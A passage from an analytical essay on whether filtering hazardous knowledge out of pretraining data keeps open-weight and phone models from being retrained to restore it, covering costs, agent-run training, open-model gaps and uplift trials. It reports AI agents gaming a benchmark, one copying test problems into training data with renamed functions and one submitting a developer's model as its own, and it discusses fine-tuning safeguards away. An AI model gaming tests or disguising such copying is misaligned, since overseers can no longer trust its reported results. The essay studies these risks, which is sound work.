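All these experiments use slow learning as a sign that knowledge is missing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) object in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that one can occur without the other.

Their simplest example is a model made of a single number, which starts at zero. It trains once on an example whose answer $Y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and then on $k$ further examples whose answer is 0. If each step moves the number a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the right answer, it ends at

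$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^k\,Y.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $k = 50$, the number has a magnitude of about $0.0005$. Its sign still reveals the answer with certainty, so no information about $Y$ has been lost. But the model's output is almost zero, and relearning $Y$ takes practically as long as it would for a model that never saw $Y$. Slow relearning would therefore wrongly suggest that the information was missing.

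Conversely, a model can show no sign of knowledge in its output and still recover it quickly. For example, a model's inner layers might already tell two diseases apart while its last layer is blank, so that it gives the same output for every patient. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model of this general kind can recover in one training step, because only the last layer needs training.

In real models, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers, but some learn faster than others. In short training runs on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published, this difference was large enough to remove most of the filtered model's apparent resistance, or to make the unfiltered model look resistant. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the earlier result is simply an artefact of how the weights are written.

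That conclusion goes further than their data. Their runs had about 3% as many training steps as O'Brien's longest run, and they ran each version three times. The filtered and unfiltered models scored almost the same, 69.3% and 68.9%, on questions they had trained on, which a model can memorise. On new questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered one 54.0%, up from 45.3% in its original form. That gain closed about 60% of the gap, with large uncertainties. Later in the paper, the researchers limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget".

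The narrower objection is still serious, because slow recovery under one training method doesn't guarantee slow recovery under another. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this objection fairly well. Their suppressed models had been trained in reverse on thousands of medical documents that the filtered models had never seen. If slow learning depended only on how little medical information the weights hold, the suppressed models should have caught up faster than the filtered ones, but they took up to 20 times longer.

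In O'Brien's experiment with unrelated text, training on encyclopaedia articles quickly revived the suppressed knowledge but did nothing for the filtered models. This is what we would expect if only the suppressed models still contained the knowledge. The evidence that filtering leaves knowledge out is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of tokens needed to restore it.

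### Device models of one to four billion parameters

Suppose a developer had filtered every drug document out of the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model. At the German speeds, training it on 0.10 million tokens of medical text would cost less than half a cent, and might be enough for it to predict journal articles as well as an unfiltered model. Training it on the 85 million tokens of the Wikipedia experiment would cost about 3 dollars. Teaching it the million facts would take some 2 billion tokens, which the earlier estimate put at 73 dollars. Only the last figure is an estimate for what a pharmacist would want, and it comes from experiments with invented biographies, because none of the filtering studies retrained a model until it could answer questions about a whole field.

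For comparison, reviving the same facts when they were only suppressed costs less than 4 cents. Filtering should therefore make a large body of facts at least a thousand times as expensive to restore. The ratios measured directly in experiments were far lower, from 1.5 to somewhat over 10. These probably understate the difference, because most of the experiments stopped when losses matched, and matching a loss takes much less text than learning a field. But the thousandfold figure combines estimates from different kinds of experiment, and no study has confirmed it.

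Filtering may not work for everything a developer wants to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were only slightly harder to retrain into answering harmful requests than unfiltered models of the same size. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but not for attitudes and manners, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in that text.

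The effect would be difficult to measure on a real device model. In O'Brien's tests, the instruction-following version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, an earlier relative of the models now on phones, scored 63.9% on WMDP-Bio and 38.1% on the harder form. The second score is only 13 points above guessing, so the effects of a complete filter and a complete recovery would both have to show up within those 13 points. Changes in the ordinary score would be larger but less informative.

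The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the length of pretraining. Many of the best small commercial models are pretrained for at least 190 times as long as Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. With so much text, even a good filter lets through many stray mentions of a subject, and facts that the model has half learned are quicker to teach. But an unfiltered model trained for that long also knows far more, so a filtered one has more to learn to match it. Nobody has published an experiment that shows which effect is larger. The language models in these studies also had either 6.9 billion parameters or at most 1.8 billion, and O'Brien's had no separate training to follow instructions, which every model on a phone has.

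## What data and skill would an attacker still need?

Computing costs too little to stop someone from restoring a missing subject to a model, even for harmful use. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good text to be harder. They argue that anyone who can run 100 training steps almost certainly has the machine, code, settings and expertise to run more. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.) Most of the effort goes into getting the first short run to work, and further steps need little more than machine time. For the drug reference, going from 100 million to 2 billion tokens on a 3-billion-parameter model adds about 70 dollars. So a safeguard that fails after a few thousand steps is hardly better than one that fails after a hundred.

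But a longer run also needs more text. Yang and colleagues found that repeating a small collection too often can make a model worse. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a high-quality training collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input. They base this on WMDP, the benchmark of proxy knowledge, whose creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

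### What the $200,000 paid for

The sum covers both text and test questions, and O'Brien's paper does not break it down. The biology part of the benchmark alone has 1,273 questions. If all the money had gone on those, each would have cost about 157 dollars, a believable price for having an expert write a question with three plausible wrong answers and a colleague check it. The benchmark has other parts, so the real price per question must be lower, but questions could easily account for most of the total.

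The text may have been much cheaper. The biology collection has 24,453 documents, so even the full $200,000 would come to only about $8 each. Someone had to select the documents, but they were scientific papers that already existed.

Text for an ordinary field can cost almost nothing. Doll and colleagues took their German medical pages from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text. Running the classifier that selected the pages would cost about $1,100 at the H100 price used earlier, excluding the researchers' time. That is far below $200,000 for a much larger collection.

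The $200,000 could also be too low for what an attacker wants, because it paid for harmless proxies. O'Brien and colleagues think the expertise to assemble truly hazardous material may be substantially harder to obtain. They also acknowledge that the link between the effort put into such a collection and the effect of training on it is "not well understood", so an expensive collection might work much better than a cheap one, or hardly better at all.

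Evidence from medicine is mixed. Doll and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhuang and colleagues in which training on 1% of a medical dataset, chosen on clear principles, worked as well as training on the whole set. That suggests careful selection can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

A second experiment makes selection look less important. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents choose training data for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them write and run code and act on the results over many steps, searched Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets. They looked for material on medicine, finance, science, mathematics and code. Two agents had only about 7% of their datasets in common, yet one model, Qwen3 4B, improved by similar amounts on medical exam questions: 2.8,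 4.3 and 4.7 percentage points.

On another model, the medical gains ranged from 7 to 15 points, so the choice of data may have mattered there. More importantly, all three agents picked from datasets that other people had already assembled for training, so much of the selection had been done for them. An obscure field would have no such datasets.

### Why good text is scarce

Suppose someone without legal training wants to teach a model the tenancy law of a small country. A search turns up current statutes, repealed ones, rulings that a higher court has since overturned, and advice pages with mistakes. A local lawyer can quickly sort the correct material from the rest. Without that sorting, the model will learn a repealed notice period as readily as the current one, because next-token training rewards it for predicting whatever the text contains.

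Software can do some of the sorting, but it usually needs examples from someone who knows the field. O'Brien and colleagues used expert-labelled examples to train a classifier that separates proxy documents from ordinary biology. More text from the right field doesn't always help. Doll and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Öncel and colleagues found that further pretraining can make a model worse at predicting text from the target field.

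Some knowledge is missing from the documents. An engineer who runs a metal 3D printer may be able to tell from the look of a layer that the print will fail, while journal articles mostly report the settings that worked. *KnowPilot* (2026) describes a system that treats such practical know-how separately from written knowledge, collecting it through simulated conversations with experts and storing the results for reuse. The design reflects its inventors' belief that documents alone are not enough, but it doesn't measure how much documents leave out.

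Rewriting the documents, as *SPA* (2026) does without test questions to guide it, won't supply this know-how. Rewriting also copies mistakes, so if the original gives the wrong notice period, hundreds of reworded versions may too.

Someone without expertise may not notice that the text is bad, even after training on it. For their failed experiment with false biology text, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model produce two versions, one obviously distorted and one with changes that a non-expert was not supposed to notice. A beginner with text like the second version could read it, train on it, see the score rise, as it often did in that experiment, and conclude that the text was good.

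### Running the training software

The skills an attacker needs include running standard training software, judging whether the training worked, and recognising wrong answers. Recent tools help a great deal with running the software and much less with the rest.

Running the software means preparing text in the right form, choosing settings and fixing whatever breaks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this alone. Each agent received a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters that could not yet follow instructions, a test on which to raise its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data.

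In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short programs. The first training job, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time, so Claude cut the set to 20,000. It then downloaded a missing settings file and trained Gemma again on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% on a small first sample to 37.3%. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62. Rank and colleagues put the GPU rental at up to about $30 per run. After they set up the machine, nobody had to write or repair any training code.

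Agents have quickly become better at training small models. In March 2026 the best one averaged 23.2% across seven tests, compared with 9.9% for a model released the previous September. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which looks up methods in a library of over 300 papers and changes one part of the training at a time. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the same four small models.

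| Version of the small models | All seven tests | Graduate science questions | Health conversations | Calling software functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 1.7 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 23.2 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 75.9 |
| Trained by TrainExplorer (November) | 39.0 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 92.0 |
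| Developers' own finished versions | 51.1 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 85.0 |

Much of the early improvement has little to do with knowledge. The pretrained models scored 8.5% on the science questions, where guessing gives 25%, because they often failed to answer in the required form. Adding a few examples to the prompt fixed most of these failures without any training. In March, models trained by the best agent scored about as well on science and health as pretrained models given those examples. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough to raise the overall score to around 30%.

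TrainExplorer's results go beyond that, and its health score is well above what examples in the prompt achieved. Its science score is only 7 points above guessing, though the developers' own versions are only 11 points above. Agents do best at function calling, in which the model must write a correctly formatted command for another program. They beat the developers at this task, but the developers were training for many abilities at once.

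Other tools package the experience of people who train models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives an agent ready-made routines for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* reports that these routines raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 19.0% to 26.9%. Most of the gain came from function calling, and the science score rose by only about one point. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that fine-tunes small models from a task description or a deployed model's mistakes, and concludes that the process "can be substantially automated". Some of the system's gains also came from the models learning the answer format.

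Companies also sell training as a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the company provides the machines and software. This spares the customer much of the same technical work as using an agent does, but the company can inspect the examples and refuse the job. An attacker would therefore have reason to train elsewhere.

These results don't show that an agent could restore a field of knowledge. A model on a phone already follows instructions, so the easiest gains have already been made. The budget of ten hours on one H100 is also too small. At the speeds of the German medical runs, that would train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 750 million tokens, less than half of what the drug reference needs at 100 exposures per fact. More time may not help much, because agents often stopped before the tenth hour when Rank and colleagues allowed twenty.

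### Judging whether it worked

Someone who can start a training run still has to decide when to stop and which version of the model to keep. Wang and colleagues gave each agent five rounds to choose data and train a model. After each round, the agent saw the model's scores on one set of questions, while the researchers kept another set hidden for the final comparison. The runs were small, using at most 15 million tokens per round.

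The strongest system, Claude Code with Opus 5, improved the hidden scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points across five subjects and three models. The other two systems averaged a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.3. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, an earlier version had better visible scores than the last one, so an owner who kept the final model would usually have missed a better one. This also weakens the argument about training steps, because running thousands more is easy but may undo earlier gains.

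The largest gain was in medicine, where Ministral 3B went from 23.7% to 38.5%. Before training, this model often failed to end its answers with an option letter, so part of the gain again came from better answer formatting. Its mathematics score fell by more than 4 points at the same time. A pharmacist who tested the model only on medicine would have overestimated how much it had learned and missed the drop in mathematics.

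The software around the agent matters too. Three programs that all used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the controlling language model produced average gains of 0.2, 2.6 and 4.3 points on Qwen3 4B. Wang and colleagues ran each program only once, so the exact ranking may not hold, but a beginner would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

Agents can also raise a score without improving the model. Rank and colleagues forbade training on the test questions and used another language model to check for violations. It flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest overall score, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, Opus had copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. The automated check may have missed some violations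 or flagged some runs wrongly, but several of the violations were plain in the agents' code.

An experienced researcher would keep some test questions away from the agent and be suspicious of a sudden jump in the score. A beginner who leaves both training and testing to the agent might accept a model that has memorised the test. Chatting with the model doesn't guard against this mistake, as the German medical runs showed.

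### Recognising wrong answers

A good test score doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If the retrained model gives a drug's half-life as nineteen hours when the label says nine, a pharmacist might notice and can check the label. Errors are harder to catch when the model combines several facts, for example to predict how three drugs will interact in a patient with kidney disease. There may be no published answer to compare against, and checking the prediction takes the expertise the user hoped to get from the model.

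A larger model can mark the answers on harmless subjects, though imperfectly, but the company that runs it can block requests on hazardous ones. An attacker would then need an expert or a set of questions with trusted answers.

Training doesn't require WMDP's questions, but an attacker without expertise needs something like them to check the result, so the cost of producing them is relevant. Multiple-choice questions also cover little of what practical work requires. A written test can show whether a model knows the recommended settings for a 3D printer, but someone has to print an object to find out whether the model's advice works on a particular machine.

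The agent experiments provide little evidence of how much this limits a user, because they measured models against fixed tests. A more useful comparison would give novices and experts the same retrained model and count the mistakes each group missed. Of the skills needed, current tools probably help least with recognising wrong answers, but this is inferred from what the tools do, not measured directly.

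### Device formats

A phone's model usually comes compressed and packaged for a particular vendor's chips and software, while standard training tools mostly expect ordinary weights. Making a retrained model run inside the phone's own features therefore takes extra work, and compressing it may remove some of the new facts. The amount of work is unknown and probably varies between vendors. The owner can easily avoid it when the developer has published a closely related model, as Google has with Gemma 4, by running the retrained version on a laptop instead.

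### Data, computing and skill compared

The table applies these estimates to medicine. "Measured" means a study recorded the result, "inferred" means the result is estimated from related evidence, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't support an estimate.

| Goal | Data | Computing for a 3-billion-parameter model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back suppressed drug facts | A few hundred related questions (inferred) | Under 4 cents (inferred) | Running a short training job (measured: agents can do this) |
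| Improve German medical knowledge | 9.5 billion tokens of public web pages (measured) | 126 H100-hours, or about 344 dollars (measured hours, current price) | A research team succeeded (measured); an agent working alone (unknown) |
| Add a million new drug facts | 20 million tokens of source text, reworded into 2 to 20 billion (inferred) | 73 to 725 dollars (inferred) | Choosing reliable sources and testing recall (inferred) |
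| Give answers that a pharmacist can rely on | Unknown | Unknown | Enough expertise to recognise wrong answers (inferred) |

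## Does it matter what the model knows when it ships?

Suppose a developer filters a hazardous subject out of the pretraining data, checks that the model lacks it, and ships the model on a hundred million phones. A sceptic could call this wasted effort. Further training can put a million facts into the model for less than a thousand dollars in computing. Someone who doesn't want to train a model can download one trained on unfiltered data. Someone who already has a text on the subject can paste it into the prompt and ask about it.

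The sceptic's argument is hard to dismiss because only one of these routes has to work. However, it shows only what is possible, and the harm depends on what people actually do. A filter that a few skilled people can get round may still hinder everyone else.

### Retraining, and the people who never do it

Most people who misuse a device model will probably never train one. They will type a question and read the answer, which depends on the weights as shipped. An AI agent can now run the training software, but restoring a filtered subject also takes a good collection of text and some way of recognising wrong answers, and a person acting on impulse has neither. It is a fairly safe guess that most people who misuse models don't train them, but nobody seems to have counted.

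Only one person has to do the training, because once they publish the model, anyone can download it without knowing how they made it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which no longer refuse requests.

Shared copies of retrained models undermine suppression more than they undermine filtering. Suppressed knowledge returns after a short training run on a few examples, so some hobbyist is likely to restore it and post the result. Restoring a filtered subject takes far more text, and for a hazardous subject that text is hard to assemble. Someone could still do it and publish the retrained model, but few people would have both the material and the motive.

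### Other models that anyone can download

The nearest substitutes for Google's newest device models, Gemini Nano 4, are the openly published Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which are almost the same models. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) calls them the foundation for Gemini Nano 4.

The open versions also run on more phones than the seven that Google had listed for Nano 4 by late August. The Decoder reports that E2B needs a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory and E4B needs one with 8. Google offers a free app that runs them on Android phones and iPhones. Soon after Gemma 4 came out, that app was the fourth most downloaded free productivity app in Apple's store, so running a separate model on a phone is no longer limited to specialists.

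Nano 4 inherits its pretraining from Gemma 4, which limits what Google can do with Nano alone. If Gemma 4 learned a subject, Google could suppress it in Nano 4, but anyone could download Gemma 4 instead. To keep the subject out of Nano 4 for good, Google would have to filter it out of Gemma 4 as well, or pay for a separate pretraining run. Google optimises Nano 4 further, so the two models may not have exactly the same knowledge, but Gemma 4's knowledge at release still matters more than what Nano 4 ships with.

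Anyone willing to use a bigger computer can get a far stronger model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model as of 3 December had scored 368.

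Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its own index to put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap is somewhat wider for cyber tasks, at six to seven months as of October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for an open model released in June, down from the six to ten months it measured earlier.

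| Source | Ability | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each time since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed since it began testing, so an open model that trails by half a year may lack those gains. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the gap look smaller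 than it is.

These large models don't fit on a phone. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. But someone with a harmful purpose doesn't need a phone. Eight rented H100s have enough memory for a model that size and cost about $22 an hour at the price used earlier. It hardly hinders that person if a 4-billion-parameter model lacks the relevant knowledge, as long as the larger model has it.

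The indexes in the table measure general ability, and a model could score at the top of all of them even if its developer had filtered weapons biology out of its training data. The sceptic's argument about substitutes therefore depends on the developers of open models leaving such subjects in.

### Filtering the open models too

Developers can filter training data as easily for open models as for closed ones, because filtering happens before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. It also costs little. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier took under 1% of the training computing, and their filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 H100s. Those 2,880 H100-hours would cost about 7,900 dollars at the price used earlier.

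If the cost grows in proportion to the text, filtering 4 to 30 trillion tokens instead of 550 billion would cost 57,000 to 430,000 dollars. That leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of testing the filter, but a developer who can pay to pretrain on that much text can afford to filter it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, is a pair of open models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, released in 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, using filters it had built for an earlier closed model. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

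Halving the biology text seems to have had little effect. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text the company had not halved, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. This is unsurprising if most of the facts are common, because a fact that appears 10,000 times in the training text still appears 5,000 times after the cut, which is plenty for a model to learn it. But O'Brien and colleagues used filters that dropped nearly every document they flagged during pretraining, and their models learned much less.

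Filtering works and developers can afford it, but nobody requires them to do it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models, but apparently not of open ones. If a single developer releases an unfiltered open model, everyone else can use it. The reply that open models can be filtered therefore has the same flaw as the sceptic's argument, since it describes what developers could do without showing that they will do it.

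Some people would also object to filtering every subject that could do harm. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in the same article that open models help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and a model that knew nothing about attacks would have been little use for that. Papadatos, also quoted there, thinks this argument overstates the benefit to defenders, because a hospital can't change its methods within a week, as a criminal group can. The objection is weaker for weapons biology, where far fewer people have a legitimate need for the hazardous details.

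The existence of other open models is a poor reason for a developer to leave knowledge of a subject in its model, because every developer could point to the others and conclude that its own release adds almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk of gpt-oss to be small, partly because other open models already scored nearly as well on most biology tests. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together reach a dangerous level. They therefore want developers to consider a model's total risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

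### Text in the prompt

Filtering keeps a subject out of a model's weights, but the model can still use information on that subject in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge, based on the abstracts of biology papers. They tested their models on each question with and without the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

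Models with circuit breaking, by contrast, often failed to answer even when given the answer, so the researchers suggest using it together with filtering. But none of their defences held when they gave a model the abstract and also trained it further, so using both defences mainly limits people who don't train models.

For harmless subjects, putting the text in the prompt often makes more sense than training. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, adding the text to the prompt raised accuracy slightly more than training on hundreds of millions of tokens did. A pharmacist who wants to know a drug's half-life can put the drug's label in the prompt. Some device models can also find text on their own. The Decoder reports that Gemma 4 can do this in Google's app by searching Wikipedia, though the search needs an internet connection.

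It's less clear how much the model helps someone who already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it, so anyone holding the abstract could have answered them without a model. In a footnote, the researchers make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use directly. Their experiment shows that a filtered model can answer questions from a passage, but by design it couldn't show that the model gives the reader any new information.

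With harder texts, a model could help by finding the relevant page among thousands, translating it or explaining its terms. Suppose the lawyer from earlier has the full tenancy code of a small country and asks how much notice a landlord must give on a lease that began before the last reform. The answer may require one section on notice periods and another on older leases. A model trained on text about leases elsewhere can probably find both sections and combine them.

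Filtering might make such reading worse. Rathi and Radford trained a model with medical tokens hidden, and it treated "cold" as meaning only low temperature. It would presumably misread many doctors' notes. A filter that drops whole documents keeps more of the vocabulary in the training data, so it may harm reading less. O'Brien and colleagues used short abstracts and easy questions, which would hardly reveal such harm. A better experiment would give filtered and unfiltered models long technical documents and ask questions that depend on several passages.

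The sceptic is therefore right that text in the prompt gets around a filter, but this helps most with texts that are easy to find and follow, for which readers need the model least. A filter should matter more when the knowledge is spread over many sources and no single passage contains the answer. Even without a filter, a device model might not help much in those cases, because small models are poor at combining facts they learned separately.

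### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the models. They trained the larger of the two to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and offensive cyber work. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, their own data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

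The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk under its own safety rules. In biology, "High" means that a model gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Even the version that OpenAI's specialists had trained for harm scored below o3 on average.

The biology results were closer than this summary suggests. In OpenAI's own tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models performed about equally well. The trained model did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although it beat them on some written questions.

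Most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from using a web browser. Extra knowledge in the weights seems to have contributed less. The training barely raised the cyber scores. The researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. This suggests that the specialised facts in a model's weights may matter less for offensive cyber work than its general ability, which a developer can't filter out without making the model worse at everything.

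OpenAI was studying its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the model. The researchers were fairly open about what they had left out. They did not give rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. More importantly, they did not try to restore the filtered text through further pretraining, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised the scores. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much protection the filter itself gave.

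It also provides only limited evidence about device models, because the researchers tested neither the 20-billion-parameter version nor anything smaller. A 4-billion-parameter model has about a thirtieth of the parameters of the one they trained. If specialists with a large budget couldn't get the bigger model clearly past o3, they would probably have done worse with a device model from the same year. But small models keep improving, and Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

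By December 2026, o3 was no longer a useful upper limit for open models. It was available in June 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the general ability of a closed model from September 2026. Anyone repeating OpenAI's experiment now would almost certainly start with a more capable model than the one OpenAI ended up with. This makes the study less reassuring about open models in general. It also strengthens the sceptic's case about phones, because an attacker with a million dollars would have no reason to start with a device model.

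### Beginners in a laboratory

A model's test scores don't show what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus, and they used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

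The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a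 much larger benefit is unlikely.

Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the people with models completed the step.

Lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong advice and beginners had trouble noticing the errors. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

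All the models in the trial were far larger than a device model and almost certainly knew more biology. If they added only a little to what beginners could find online, a phone's model would probably have added less. Participants also had a laboratory and materials provided, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

In other respects, the trial may underestimate the risk. It used models from mid-2025, and later models make fewer mistakes and can guide a person through longer tasks. People have also become more used to working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. No similar trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The result is also weak evidence about cyber attacks, where a beginner can run a model's code straight away and needs no skill with laboratory equipment.

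The researchers also did not compare filtered with unfiltered models, so even a large benefit from using models would not have shown how much came from specialised knowledge and how much from patient explanations of things anyone can look up.

### Who would notice the difference

The knowledge a phone's model ships with largely determines the answer a casual user gets, but it rarely determines whether a dangerous project succeeds. A casual user asks out of curiosity or anger and gives up if the answer is useless. Such a person would not have got far even with a good answer. In the trial, about 94% of the participants failed to complete the central tasks after weeks of paid work in a good laboratory.

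What a model knows about harmless subjects when it ships matters because a casual user may act on its answer within minutes. A parent who asks how much of a medicine to give a child could seriously harm the child if the answer is wrong. For most owners, a gap in the model's medical knowledge is therefore a bigger risk than its knowledge of weapons biology. Developers thus have a reason to filter out dangerous knowledge narrowly and check what else the filter removes.

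A skilled team has subject experts, people who can train models, and enough money to rent computers. It would start with a large open model, so what a phone's model knows would matter little to it. Even if every developer of open models filtered the subject out, the team could collect the texts itself and tell good ones from bad. Filtering would make the work slower and more expensive but would be unlikely to stop it. A team with that much expertise may not need a model's help anyway.

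The most difficult case is someone who is determined but untrained. Such people are rare, but device models reach so many owners that even one in a million would be well over a hundred people. If the phone's model can't answer their questions, they will look for another model. As long as one good open model covers the subject, the filter on the phone delays them by perhaps an afternoon.

If every good open model lacked the subject, someone who doesn't know the field would have to find reliable texts, have an agent train a model on them, and then judge the answers. Leaving the subject out of models before release could then change the outcome, but only if nearly all developers of capable open models did so, and filtering one device model achieves little by itself.

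The value of such a filter also depends on what else holds a beginner back. Few participants in the 2025 trial finished, even though their models had no filter on dangerous requests, so withholding some facts would have made little difference. If later models get better at guiding beginners through practical work, missing facts could become the main obstacle, and filtering would matter more. Filtering can't affect the unfiltered models that developers have already published, so it can only withhold what newer models would add.
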